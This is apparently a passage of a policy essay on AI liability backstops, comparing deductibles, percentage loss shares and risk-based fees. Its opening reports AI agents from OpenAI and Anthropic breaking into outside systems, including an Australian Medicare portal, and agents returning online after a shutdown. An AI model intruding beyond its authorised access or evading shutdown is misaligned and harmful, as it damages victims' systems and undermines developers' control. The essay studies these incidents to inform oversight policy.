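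In the third case, the developer took the longest to tell the victim after identifying the incident. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on September 10, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the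 company's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had missed the breach.

| | First known access | Developer identified it | Developer told the victim | Public learned of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April (earliest) | July 23–24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |

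Detection was slow in all three cases, taking between eight days and about three months. The time from identifying an incident to telling the victim varied much more, from about a day or less at Hugging Face to at least 29 days for the Medicare portal. Detection depends on monitoring that the developer must build beforehand. Once the developer knows whose systems its agents entered, telling the victim takes little more than a decision and an email. The victim can't fix the weakness until it knows about it.

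Developers can apparently detect problems faster by investing in monitoring. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate with hindsight, and METR did not check OpenAI's claims as part of its investigation. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule deals with the hesitation that let the June test continue.

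Training may also limit losses. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the newest of the three models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real in its reasoning, while the oldest had continued after doing the same. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but if the pattern held, a model could limit some losses before anyone saw an alert.

The incidents also show that disclosure can help people the discloser never harmed. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found three intrusions that might otherwise have stayed hidden. OpenAI gained nothing financially from that discovery. Disclosing an incident may even increase what a developer pays in damages, because victims learn whom to sue.

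None of these incidents caused losses close to a plausible deductible for a public backstop. With a $5 billion deductible, OpenAI and Anthropic would have owed all the damage for which they were liable, so their slow reactions can't have resulted from a government paying for the excess. A developer's actions after an accident begins evidently matter, but these cases give no evidence of how a percentage share would change those actions in a $100 billion disaster.

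### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These developers can't recall the copies, see how people use them, or cut off someone who uses one as a weapon. Customers who run a model on their own computers can also ignore a corrected version.

OpenAI's response to the July attack depended on having kept its weights private. It deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, an internal prototype, and restricted its own researchers' access to it (OpenAI 2026). Even inside one company, the shutdown took time. OpenAI had reports by July 23 that everything running on that family of models had been shut down, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. If the weights had been public, copies might have been running in thousands of places OpenAI didn't know about.

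A developer of an open model therefore has to take most of its precautions before release. It can test the model more thoroughly, train it to refuse dangerous requests, offer it from its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, or decide not to publish them. After release it can warn possible victims and help them repair their systems, but it can't switch the model off. A developer whose weights are stolen is in much the same position, except that it didn't choose when they got out.

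The problem will grow if open models become more capable, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to match the hacking ability of its own soon. Open release leaves the developer with almost no control over losses, but it can also reduce some of them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when such work would usually take days.

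### Disasters beyond the developer's reach

A sceptic could still doubt that developers can affect the size of a real catastrophe. The worst risks that Trout and colleagues consider include biological and other weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over an AI system. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen and releases it, the developer can close the person's account, but the disease will still spread. If an AI system has escaped its developer's control, the developer can no longer switch it off. This happened on a small scale in the July attack, when agents were back on the internet three days after OpenAI took the compromised system offline.

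There is good reason to expect developers to have less control over a typical loss above $5 billion than over a typical accident. Accidents that a developer contains early never reach the backstop, so the losses that do will tend to be those that nobody could contain. The sceptic can add that a charge on the excess would therefore fall mainly on developers that had already done what they could. Still, an accident that has passed $5 billion may end at $20 billion or at $200 billion, and the difference may depend on whether the developer paid for monitoring and response plans years earlier.

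Reacting early is also more valuable when damage spreads by itself, as long as the developer can still stop it. Suppose the total damage doubles every day and reaches $100 billion on the tenth day. Stopping it a day earlier would halve the loss, and stopping it three days earlier would leave $12.5 billion. On the first day the damage would be below $200 million. But if the spread no longer depends on the developer's model after the second day, the developer has only two days to act.

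Rewarding developers for reducing losses can make sense even if most disasters can't be controlled. In the earlier example of a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, if a response plan let the developer contain only one in ten such disasters, holding the loss to $20 billion, it would save society $80 billion once in a thousand years on average, or $80 million a year. A precaution that cut the probability of all such disasters by a tenth would save $100 million a year, so the sceptic might well be right to put prevention first. The response plan would still be worth buying at any price up to $80 million a year, but under a pure deductible the developer would save nothing by buying it.

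If the developer could contain none of these disasters, the plan would be worthless and only prevention would matter. Nobody knows what proportion a developer could contain, because no AI disaster of this size has happened. It presumably depends on the kind of disaster. Containment seems hardest for an engineered pathogen or harm done with openly released weights, and easiest for a defective model running on the developer's own servers, where the developer can see the damage and stop it sooner than anyone else.

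## What a percentage share adds, and what it leaves undone

Under a plain $5 billion deductible, a developer that halves a $100 billion loss saves nothing. If it also owes 10% of the loss above the deductible, it saves $5 billion, or an expected $50 million a year if the yearly chance of such an accident is 1%.

### A share compared with a larger deductible

In the earlier example, precaution A halves the probability of the disaster, precaution B halves its size, and each is worth $500 million a year to society. With the 10% share and neither precaution, the developer expects to pay $145 million a year. A halves that, saving the developer $72.5 million a year. B reduces the loss to $50 billion, of which the developer pays the $5 billion deductible and 10% of the remaining $45 billion. That averages $95 million a year, so B saves the developer $50 million a year.

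But the percentage share also raises the developer's cost in a $100 billion loss from $5 billion to $14.5 billion, and perhaps any contract that charged it that much would work just as well. We can check this with a pure deductible of $14.5 billion, which costs the developer the same in that loss.

| Terms | Developer pays for a $100 billion loss | Yearly saving from A | Yearly saving from B |
|---|---|---|---|
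| $5 billion deductible | $5 billion | $25 million | $0 |
| $14.5 billion deductible | $14.5 billion | $72.5 million | $0 |
| $5 billion deductible and 10% share | $14.5 billion | $72.5 million | $50 million |

The larger deductible rewards A just as well as the share does, so A's extra reward comes entirely from charging the developer more. The reward for B comes entirely from the share, because B still leaves a loss of $50 billion, far above either deductible.

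The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that deductibles and copayments are simply the absence of insurance and shouldn't count as a tool against moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concedes that they have a point, but replies that even a small payment by the insured can have an outsized effect on its behaviour. The table suggests a further reply, since the two $14.5 billion contracts leave the developer equally uninsured against a $100 billion loss but only one rewards it for containing the loss.

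The larger deductible gives a developer more reason to limit the damage in smaller accidents. If a loss would otherwise reach $10 billion, a developer with a $14.5 billion deductible saves a dollar for every dollar of damage it prevents, while one with the 10% share saves ten cents. The developer pays the same amount under both contracts only when the loss is $100 billion. For a $20 billion loss, it pays $14.5 billion under the larger deductible and $6.5 billion under the share. Someone who expects most accidents above $5 billion to cause less than $15 billion in damage should probably prefer the larger deductible.

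For a disaster that would cost L, the developer receives a fraction c of the public benefit when it makes the loss slightly smaller. When it makes the disaster slightly less likely, it receives

c + (1 − c) × D/L.

In the example these fractions are 10% for containment and 14.5% for prevention, close enough that the developer will usually rank precautions as society would. Under the $5 billion deductible alone, it preferred cutting the probability by a tenth, worth $100 million a year to society, to containing the loss at $6 billion, worth $940 million. With the share added, cutting the probability saves the developer $14.5 million a year and containing the loss saves it $94 million. A small bias towards prevention remains, so the developer would still narrowly prefer a preventive measure worth $70 million to society to a containment measure worth $100 million.

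### The other nine tenths

A 10% share gives the developer only a tenth of the benefit of reducing a loss above the deductible. If precaution B cost $60 million a year, the developer would turn it down, although it is worth $500 million. The response plan described earlier, which could contain one disaster in ten, is worth $80 million a year to society and $8 million to the developer.

A developer that receives only a tenth of the savings from its precautions can still take much more than a tenth of the care, because the first precautions are often the cheapest. Suppose a developer can improve its monitoring in three steps, which cost $10 million, $20 million and $40 million a year and reduce the expected loss by $300 million, $150 million and $60 million, all of it above the deductible. All three are worth their cost to society. The developer saves only $30 million, $15 million and $6 million,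 so it takes just the first step, which still achieves almost 60% of the possible reduction in expected loss. If the first step had cost $100 million, the developer would have taken none of them.

The share works best once a disaster is under way, when the developer's cost of stopping the damage is small compared with the damage itself. In the earlier case of the faulty model, damage has reached $8 billion and is heading for $100 billion, and a shutdown would cost the developer $200 million in revenue. With a 10% share, the developer would pay another $9.2 billion if the damage reached $100 billion, so it would gain by shutting down even if it saw only a 3% chance of that happening. Counting only the lost revenue and the further damage, society would gain from a shutdown at a chance of about 0.2%, so the developer would still wait too long in some cases.

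### What the argument assumes

The case for a share has four premises:

1. The law makes the developer liable for the loss.
2. The developer can affect how likely a large loss is, or how large it becomes.
3. The government can't observe all of the developer's care and charge for its absence.
4. The developer can pay its share.

If all four conditions hold, a share gives the developer a reason to take precautions that the government can neither require nor price. If the developer isn't liable, there is nothing for the percentage to apply to. If the developer can affect the probability of a disaster but not its size, a larger deductible works just as well. If the government can see and price every precaution, a fee alone can be enough. And if the developer can't pay its share, the share adds no incentive.

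### Liability rules and other contributors

Courts could hold a developer liable in two main ways. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Parra and Winter explain that, under ideal conditions, strict liability makes a single injurer bear all the costs of its decisions, so it chooses the right amount of both care and the risky activity.

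A negligence rule can make the share look unnecessary. Suppose precaution B costs $60 million a year and courts consider it part of reasonable care. A developer that omits B risks paying $14.5 billion, or $145 million a year on average. It therefore adopts B, because it then owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Under strict liability it would not adopt B, because B would save it only $50 million a year.

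But this works only if the court knows about B and can tell whether the developer adopted it. The share is meant for precautions that outsiders can't easily check, and courts will have trouble checking them too. Parra and Winter add that a negligence rule doesn't restrain the amount of activity. A careful developer could go from 100 business customers to 1,000, raise the possible loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, and still owe nothing. Under strict liability with the 10% share, its possible payment would rise from $5.5 billion to $14.5 billion. And if a backstop covered only legal liability, it might pay nothing to the victims of a developer that had not been negligent.

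AI disasters will often have several causes. A bank might connect a faulty model to its payment system without adequate checks, and a criminal might then exploit the fault. If a court assigns the developer 40% of a $100 billion loss, and the backstop's terms apply to that $40 billion, the developer pays $8.5 billion. Precaution B would halve the developer's part to $20 billion and reduce its payment to $6.5 billion, saving it an average of $20 million a year. The nominal share is still 10%, but the developer receives only 4% of what B is worth to society.

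A court may be unable to assign any of the loss to the developer. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, unless the law changes, developers are unlikely to be liable for many of the harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because the cause would be hard to establish.

In his paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes making developers of the most advanced models strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer, even if others contributed. In the example, the whole $100 billion would then count toward the developer's liability, and its effective share would be the full 10%. But Trout and colleagues point out that the liable party can generally still recover money from others. If the developer's contracts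 let it pass half of every payment on to its customers, its effective share would be 5%.

Exclusive liability also leaves the bank in this example with less reason to check its payment system. The underlying difficulty, as Parra and Winter describe it, is that several parties may influence an accident but there is only one set of damages to divide among them, so strict liability can't make each bear the full cost. A backstop loosens this constraint somewhat because the government pays most of the loss. The government could charge the developer and the bank each 10% of the whole excess and still collect far less than the total damage. That would require a statute that set aside the usual rules for dividing damages, and no AI proposal discussed so far includes one.

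A developer can also reduce its liability without reducing the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of a company that destroys the records of its own negligence. A percentage share strengthens this temptation in very large disasters. Under a pure deductible, a developer that already owes the full $5 billion gains nothing by hiding evidence about another $10 billion of damage, but with a 10% share it could save $1 billion. Trout and colleagues report signs that companies with cyber insurance already suppress forensic findings for fear of creating evidence against themselves. Strict liability would help because evidence of carelessness would matter less. A legal duty to disclose incidents would also help, but neither measure would stop a developer from disputing that its model caused the damage.

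### Whether developers would respond

Even a developer that could contain a disaster might not try harder to do so if it had to pay a share of the cost. Trout argues that spending on safety against extreme risks is probably inelastic, meaning it changes little as the possible liability grows. He expects raising a cap on liability far above about $200 billion to reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

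He gives no data for this judgement, which concerns sums far larger than the $14.5 billion in the example. Doing less isn't always bad, since releasing a model to fewer customers is one of the surest ways to limit a loss. But the public misses out on any benefits the wider release would have brought.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* doubts more broadly that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. The author believes that competition for a market the companies regard as enormously valuable, together with the overconfidence common among founders, matters more than the money at risk. This is an intuition about two executives, and holding cash in reserve is different from paying for each further dollar of damage. Still, overconfidence could weaken the effect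 of the share, which depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. A developer that puts the yearly probability at 0.1% when it is really 1% will value precaution B at $5 million instead of $50 million.

Competition may also favor companies that make that mistake, since the one that builds the most powerful systems fastest may well be the one that most underestimates the risk. Executives' short tenures add to the problem. A disaster with a 1% yearly probability has only about a 5% chance of happening during an executive's five years in charge, so the losses from neglecting precaution B will probably fall on a successor, if they occur at all.

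### Why the share is not 100%

In textbook insurance, the insured's share of the loss stays below 100% because the insured is averse to risk. Parra and Winter show that when the insurer cannot observe the insured's care, the best contract always provides some insurance but never full insurance. If the insured bears none of the loss, making it bear a small share improves its care and adds almost no burden of risk, because for small shares that burden grows roughly with the square of the percentage. A similar argument favours a small share over a pure deductible whenever care affects the size of large losses.

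A large AI developer's limited ability to pay is a better reason than risk aversion for setting its share at 10% instead of 50%, since it may care little about risk on sums it can comfortably afford. In a $100 billion loss, each percentage point adds $950 million to the developer's bill. It owes $24 billion at 20%, $52.5 billion at 50%, and the full $100 billion at 100%. Once the bill exceeds its assets, a higher percentage mainly adds to a debt it will never pay.

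*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, somewhat more than the $14.5 billion in the example. It judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, that many of the smaller startups probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might if investors were still willing to give them new capital. These judgements rest on finances from 2025, and the leading startups are worth far more now. But investors might still refuse, since a developer would need their money just after its product had caused a catastrophe.

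A larger share could make it harder for a developer to raise money even if no disaster occurs. Parra and Winter observe that lenders bear the cost when a borrower goes bankrupt, so a company that could commit to full insurance would pay less for its debt. By the same logic, a developer that might owe $50 billion after one accident would pay more to borrow than one that might owe $14.5 billion.

The developer might try to insure its share, but the available cover is limited. The traditional tests of insurability, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* traces to Berliner's 1982 work, include whether the largest possible loss is limited and whether the premium is acceptable to both sides. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that even companies with several very large policies have no more than about $20 billion of cover in total. AI developers can't currently buy anything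 close to that much, and even a developer that could would be able to fully insure its payments in a $100 billion loss only if its share were below about 16%.

Developers who insured their share of the losses would have less incentive to take care, just as if they had insured the deductible, unless the insurer rewarded care with a lower premium. The government could require developers to keep the share uninsured, much as private insurers restrict their payments when a customer has other cover. Or it could allow the insurance and hope that an insurer with billions at stake would inspect developers more competently than a public agency.

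Trout argues that unlimited liability would make premiums prohibitive, and that advanced AI may benefit the public in ways developers are never paid for. If so, making developers bear every cost could lead them to build too little. This is an argument for a subsidy, and a government that accepts it should state the subsidy's size. In the example, with no fee for the backstop, the subsidy is $855 million a year.

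This suggests that each developer's share should be as large as it can reliably pay and finance, and the theory gives no particular reason to set it at 10%. A developer that could safely pay $50 billion could bear a 47% share of a $100 billion loss, while one that could pay only $10 billion could bear about 5%.

### A fee that follows the risk

If a government knew exactly how dangerous each developer was, it could instead charge a yearly fee, before any accident, equal to the government's expected payment. With a plain $5 billion deductible, that fee would be $950 million. Precaution B would lower the expected payment to $450 million, so the fee would fall by $500 million, exactly what B is worth to society. Precaution A would save the developer $475 million in fees and $25 million under the deductible, also $500 million in total. If the fee adjusted this accurately to every change in the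 developer's care, a percentage share would be unnecessary.

Real fees have been much cruder. Trout reports that in the US nuclear scheme, the government set a plant's indemnity fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same fault, because a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but not by improving its monitoring.

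Trout's proposed survey of experts and developers is meant to do better. Respondents would estimate, for example, how likely a model trained with a given amount of computation is to cause a particular disaster within a given time. The fee for a training run would then depend on how much computation it used, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers would also learn from the survey questions which dangers they had to reduce to lower their fees. Trout expects this to cost less than detailed inspections, and developers could reveal what their private information implies about risk without revealing the information itself.

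He recognises that respondents could cheat by coordinating their answers. He proposes heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers, and a ban on participants polling the experts shortly before the official survey. He also says the survey method needs more testing.

Even honest answers might miss much of what matters here, because a question about the likelihood of a disaster will detect precaution A more easily than precaution B. The survey would detect B only if respondents were asked separately about $50 billion and $100 billion disasters and knew how well a particular developer could contain one. The person best placed to know works for that developer, but Trout leaves a developer's own estimate out of its fee as one safeguard against understated risks. Most of the other respondents would be independent experts who had never seen the developer's response team at work. Answers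 score well when they prove more common than people predicted, so a fact that only one insider knows may earn little credit.

Timing is another weakness. The fee scale would stay fixed between surveys, which Trout suggests holding yearly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would mean eightfold growth between surveys. A developer that has already paid the fee for a training run also can't lower it by shutting the model down quickly during a disaster. It might pay a lower fee next time, but with a 10% share of the losses it would save $100 million for every billion dollars of damage it prevented.

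The fee addresses some weaknesses of the share. An overconfident developer pays according to other people's estimates of the risk, and its current executives must pay it this year. The fee also works for disasters that would bankrupt the developer, since the government collects it beforehand. Trout would spend the revenue on safety research, matching developers' contributions more generously when more developers support the same project. Paying a share of its own losses gives a developer no reason to fund research that mainly prevents accidents at other companies.

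These differences are a good reason to use both the fee and the share, although the share adds less as the fee becomes more accurate. Suppose the experts detect B but credit it with only 40% of its true effect on the government's expected payments. With a plain deductible, the fee would fall by $200 million a year. Adding the 10% share makes the government's payments smaller, so the fee would fall by only $180 million, but the developer would also save $50 million through its share. The total saving would be $230 million, which is $30 million more than with the deductible alone. If the experts judged B perfectly, the share would add nothing. If they didn't know about B, the fee wouldn't change, and the developer would save only the $50 million from its share.

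## Constant or rising shares

A developer could also owe $14.5 billion for a $100 billion loss if the percentage it pays above the deductible rises with the size of the loss. Suppose it pays 5% of the loss between $5 billion and $50 billion, and 14.5% of anything above $50 billion. In a $100 billion loss, it owes $5 billion under the deductible, $2.25 billion at the lower rate and $7.25 billion at the higher rate, for a total of $14.5 billion. As with income-tax brackets, the higher rate applies only to the part of the loss above $50 billion.

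The two schedules compare as follows, in billions of dollars.

| Loss | Developer pays, constant 10% | Developer pays, 5% then 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5 | 5.75 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 7.25 |
| 100 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 200 | 24.5 | 29 |

Compared with the constant share, the rising share gives the developer more incentive to limit extreme losses and less to limit middling ones. Cutting a loss from $100 billion to $50 billion saves the developer $5 billion under the constant share and $7.25 billion under the rising one. Cutting a loss from $50 billion to $5 billion saves it $4.5 billion under the constant share and $2.25 billion under the rising one.

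With these particular numbers, the rising schedule also means that the developer pays exactly 14.5% of the whole loss for any loss of $50 billion or more. Halving a $100 billion loss is therefore worth as much to the developer as halving its probability, and precautions A and B would each save it $72.5 million a year. Under the constant share, B saved only $50 million, which left a small bias towards prevention.

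The rising share has a drawback if mid-sized losses are more common. Suppose that, besides the 1% chance of a $100 billion loss, the developer has a 3% chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. A response plan that cut the $50 billion loss to $20 billion would save the developer an expected $90 million a year under the constant share but only $45 million under the rising one. The developer's expected payments would also be $67.5 million a year lower under the rising share, because losses reach the lower layers more often than the upper ones.

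Once a disaster is under way, the developer's incentive to stop it depends on how large the damage would otherwise become. If damage stands at $8 billion and is heading for $100 billion, stopping it saves the developer $9.2 billion under the constant share and $9.35 billion under the rising one. If it is heading for only $50 billion, the savings are $4.2 billion and $2.1 billion.

### When a larger loss is stronger evidence

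In the theory of insurance, the best schedule depends on what the size of a loss reveals about how careful the developer was. Suppose an accident can cost $20 billion, $50 billion or $100 billion. The government can't see whether the developer was careful, but it knows how likely each loss is in either case. It can divide the probability of a given loss under carelessness by its probability under care. The loss is evidence of carelessness if this ratio is above one and of care if it is below one.

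The table gives two invented examples. In both, the developer pays a base of $5 billion plus $2 billion for each point of the ratio.

| Example | Loss | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Ratio | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness shows late | $20 billion | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | $6 billion |
| | $50 billion | 30% | 30% | 1 | $7 billion |
| | $100 billion | 10% | 40% | 4 | $13 billion |
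| Carelessness shows early | $20 billion | 70% | 35% | 0.5 | $6 billion |
| | $50 billion | 20% | 40% | 2 | $9 billion |
| | $100 billion | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | $10 billion |

In both examples, the ratio rises with the loss, so a larger loss is always stronger evidence of low care. Economists call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Parra and Winter show that when it holds, the dollar amount the insured bears should never fall as the loss grows.

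The property doesn't imply that the percentage should rise with the loss. If carelessness shows mainly at larger losses, the charge grows by $1 billion over the $30 billion between the small and middling losses, or about 3% of the added loss, and then by $6 billion over the next $50 billion, or 12%. If carelessness shows mainly at smaller losses, the share falls from 10% to 2%. A pure deductible also has the property, because the payment stays level above it.

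Parra and Winter use "coinsurance" to mean the dollars that the insured bears. Their statement that the best coinsurance is non-decreasing in the loss is therefore about the insured's total dollars, not its percentage of each further dollar.

Even the dollar amount the insured pays can fall as the loss grows if the property fails. Parra and Winter give an example with four possible losses, of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without care, their probabilities are 10%, 40%, 10% and 40%, and care moves them towards 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. More care makes large losses less likely overall, but losses of 2 and 4 are evidence of carelessness. The best contract therefore charges the insured more for a loss of 2 than for a loss of 3.

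A government could hardly adopt such a schedule, because a developer facing a loss of 2 would gain by letting it grow to 3. Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, rule out such contracts from the start. Like Assa, they require that neither side profit from a worse result, since otherwise one of them might sabotage the project, or the agent might borrow money to make the result look better. Under a backstop, the developer's share of each further dollar of loss must therefore lie between zero and 100%. Both schedules in the opening comparison meet this requirement.

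### What different kinds of loss imply

For losses that can take any size, Parra and Winter state the condition for the best contract as a formula. Write f(x) for the probability density of a loss of x, and f_a(x) for the change in that density when the developer takes slightly more care. If extra care makes a loss of x less likely, f_a(x) is negative, and −f_a(x)/f(x) measures how strongly such a loss points to a lack of care. Let b(x) be the dollars the developer bears, w its wealth, r its premium and u′ the value to it of one more dollar. The condition is

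u′(w − r − b(x)) × (1 + μ f_a(x)/f(x)) = λ,

where λ and μ are positive constants that depend on the cost of cover and the importance of incentives. If μ were zero, the developer's final wealth would have to be the same after every loss. With a positive μ, the developer ends up poorer after losses that suggest carelessness.

The formula becomes simple if the developer has logarithmic utility, so that a 10% fall in wealth hurts it equally whether it is rich or poor. Then u′ is one divided by wealth, and rearranging gives

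b(x) = constant − (μ/λ) × f_a(x)/f(x).

The dollar amount the developer bears rises linearly with the evidence of low care. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) finds the same relationship for wages, where a worker with logarithmic utility is paid in proportion to the evidence of effort. The shape of the developer's schedule then depends on how the evidence grows with the loss.

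Consider an exponential loss, for which every extra $10 billion of damage reduces the probability of going further by the same proportion. If m is the average loss and care lowers it at the rate −m′, then

−f_a(x)/f(x) = (−m′/m²) × (x − m).

The evidence grows by the same amount with every further dollar, so the developer should pay a constant percentage.

Catastrophes in many fields fit a Pareto distribution better. The probability that the loss exceeds x is then (s/x)^α, where s is the smallest loss in the tail and a higher α means that extreme losses are rarer. If care raises α at the rate α′, then

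−f_a(x)/f(x) = α′ × (ln(x/s) − 1/α).

The evidence now grows with the logarithm of the loss, so each doubling adds the same number of dollars to the developer's bill. If $9.5 billion is spread this way over losses between $5 billion and $100 billion, the developer pays about $2.2 billion per doubling. It would pay 44% of the damage between $5 billion and $10 billion but only 4.4% of the damage between $50 billion and $100 billion. Precaution B would save it $22 million a year. The US deposit insurer, the FDIC, once used a falling percentage, charging banks a lower share of losses above a threshold.

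A rising percentage is best when extreme losses are rarer than under the exponential distribution and care makes them rarer still. If the probability of a loss exceeding x is exp(−(x/s)²) and care lowers s, the dollars the developer bears should grow with the square of the loss. In all these cases, if care also makes accidents less likely, the formula adds a fixed amount to the charge for every accident, which is roughly what the deductible does.

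The type of precaution matters as well as the type of loss. Suppose that in a Pareto tail the yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion is 2%, above $20 billion 1%, above $100 billion 0.2% and above $200 billion 0.1%. A precaution that halves every loss cuts the chance of a loss above $10 billion to 1% and above $100 billion to 0.1%. Halving the probability of every accident would give the same figures. Within the tail, a large loss is then no better evidence about care than a smaller one, so Holmstrom's argument for a flat charge applies even though the precaution reduces the size of losses.

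This counts against the view that a share must be better than a deductible whenever care affects the size of a loss. A pure deductible would reward a developer for halving every loss, because fewer losses would reach $5 billion. But it wouldn't reward a late shutdown, or any other measure that leaves the loss above $5 billion.

### How far to trust the formula

The results also depend on how much the developer dislikes risk. Azevedo and Wolff list contracts for people who are more or less cautious than logarithmic utility assumes. When reversed to apply to an exponential loss, their formulas give a rising percentage for a more cautious developer and a falling percentage for a less cautious developer. In Holmstrom's example, a less cautious repairman is paid according to how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The running time follows an exponential distribution, but the repairman's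 optimal pay grows with the square of a linear function of that time rather than linearly. Holmstrom adds that it is easy to construct examples whose sharing rules are "concave or linear or even two-peaked".

Very fat tails cause a different problem. Azevedo and Wolff consider Student's t distribution, which resembles the bell curve but makes extreme results much more common. A moderately bad result then suggests low effort, but an extremely bad one probably reflects bad luck. If AI losses followed this pattern, a $300 billion disaster might be weaker evidence of a developer's carelessness than a $60 billion one. A charge based on that evidence would have to fall as losses grew. Since a government can't safely allow that, it would have to settle for a flat charge on extreme losses.

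The formula also considers only small changes in care. A contract might make the developer unwilling to take slightly less care but willing to give up on care altogether. Parra and Winter follow convention and ignore this possibility, but admit that the conditions known to justify doing so are restrictive. Azevedo and Wolff prove that checking small changes is enough if the contract leaves the agent well enough off, because giving up is then much worse for the agent than doing the intended work. In their main example, this method fails when the contract need only match an outside wage of −$1,000, but works for every positive wage they illustrate. Their proof requires results that can take any value, positive or negative, so it doesn't cover exponential losses. However, the method also worked in most of their numerical examples with an exponential distribution.

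Nobody has the data to say how losses from AI catastrophes are distributed or how a developer's care changes that distribution, so the theory can't be used to decide whether the developer should pay 10% throughout or 5% followed by 14.5%. A government that wants rising percentages needs a reason to believe that extreme losses are much stronger evidence about care than mid-sized ones.

### A firm that does not mind risk

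If a large developer is close to risk-neutral over sums it can afford, the main constraint on the contract is that the developer can't pay more than it has. Innes (1990) studied this situation for an entrepreneur and an investor, and Poblete and Spulber generalise his result. The best contract is usually debt, where the investor takes everything if the project does badly and the entrepreneur keeps every dollar left after repaying the loan.

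Under Innes's debt contract, the entrepreneur loses everything in the worst outcomes, because those are the outcomes effort does most to avoid. But an entrepreneur who will be left with nothing doesn't care whether the project falls short by a little or a lot, so the contract gives it no reason to make those outcomes less bad. The equivalent backstop would charge a developer a fixed fee and then make it bear every dollar of damage until its money runs out, which is a pure deductible as large as the whole company. Innes's result therefore supports taking large sums from developers after terrible outcomes, but it doesn't by itself support a rising percentage.

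Poblete and Spulber also identify when another contract is better, using a "critical ratio" for each outcome. The ratio compares the extra effort from a steeper reward at that point with the cost of that reward. The agent should bear all of each additional dollar where the ratio is above a cutoff and none where it is below. If the ratio rises as outcomes improve, the best contract is debt. If it falls, the best contract is a bonus with a cap, which suits cases where effort is most productive when luck is bad. If it stays constant, a fixed percentage is one of many equally good contracts. They expect debt to be the most common case.

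The backstop equivalent of a capped bonus would make the developer pay nothing at first and then every dollar of the largest losses. This fits precaution B, which only removes damage between $50 billion and $100 billion. Suppose the government kept the $5 billion deductible, charged the developer nothing for losses between $5 billion and $50 billion, and charged it 19% of losses above that. The developer would still owe $14.5 billion for a $100 billion loss, and B would save the developer $95 million a year. But a developer facing a $50 billion loss would save nothing by limiting the loss to $5 billion.

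A schedule can also lead developers to gamble. Suppose a developer can shut a model down and end the damage at $50 billion, or try a risky repair that is equally likely to end it at $5 billion or $95 billion. The average loss is the same, and under the constant 10% share the developer pays an average of $9.5 billion either way. Under the rising share, it pays $7.25 billion if it shuts the model down and about $9.4 billion on average if it tries the repair. Under the falling percentages suggested by the Pareto case, trying the repair would cut its average payment from about $12.3 billion to $9.7 billion.

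Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, study an agent who can add this kind of noise to its results at no cost. They find that linear contracts work best if the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability. In a backstop, a linear contract would mean a constant share. This is a good reason to be wary of shares that fall as losses grow, even if losses follow a Pareto distribution, but not of rising shares, which discourage gambling. Neither constant nor rising shares remove the problem at the deductible, where a developer might still take a bad gamble for a chance of keeping the loss below $5 billion.

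### Steps in practice

A government that adopts rising percentages should apply each one only to the damage within its own bracket. Suppose instead that the developer paid 5% of the whole excess for a loss of up to $50 billion, and 10% for anything larger. It would still owe $14.5 billion for a $100 billion loss, but its payment would jump from $7.25 billion to $9.5 billion as the loss crossed $50 billion. With a loss of $51 billion, it could pay victims $1 billion privately, keep the official figure at $50 billion and save $1.35 billion. If it could hide the last $1 billion of damage instead, it would save $2.35 billion.

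With brackets, the developer's payment doesn't jump at the threshold, but the developer still gains more by concealing damage above it than below it. Hiding $1 billion of damage, or arguing its value down by that much, saves the developer $50 million if the total loss is below $50 billion and $145 million if it is above. Under a constant share, it saves $100 million anywhere above the deductible. A rising share therefore makes the developer fight harder over the largest losses, where the evidence is probably worst, and less hard over mid-sized ones.

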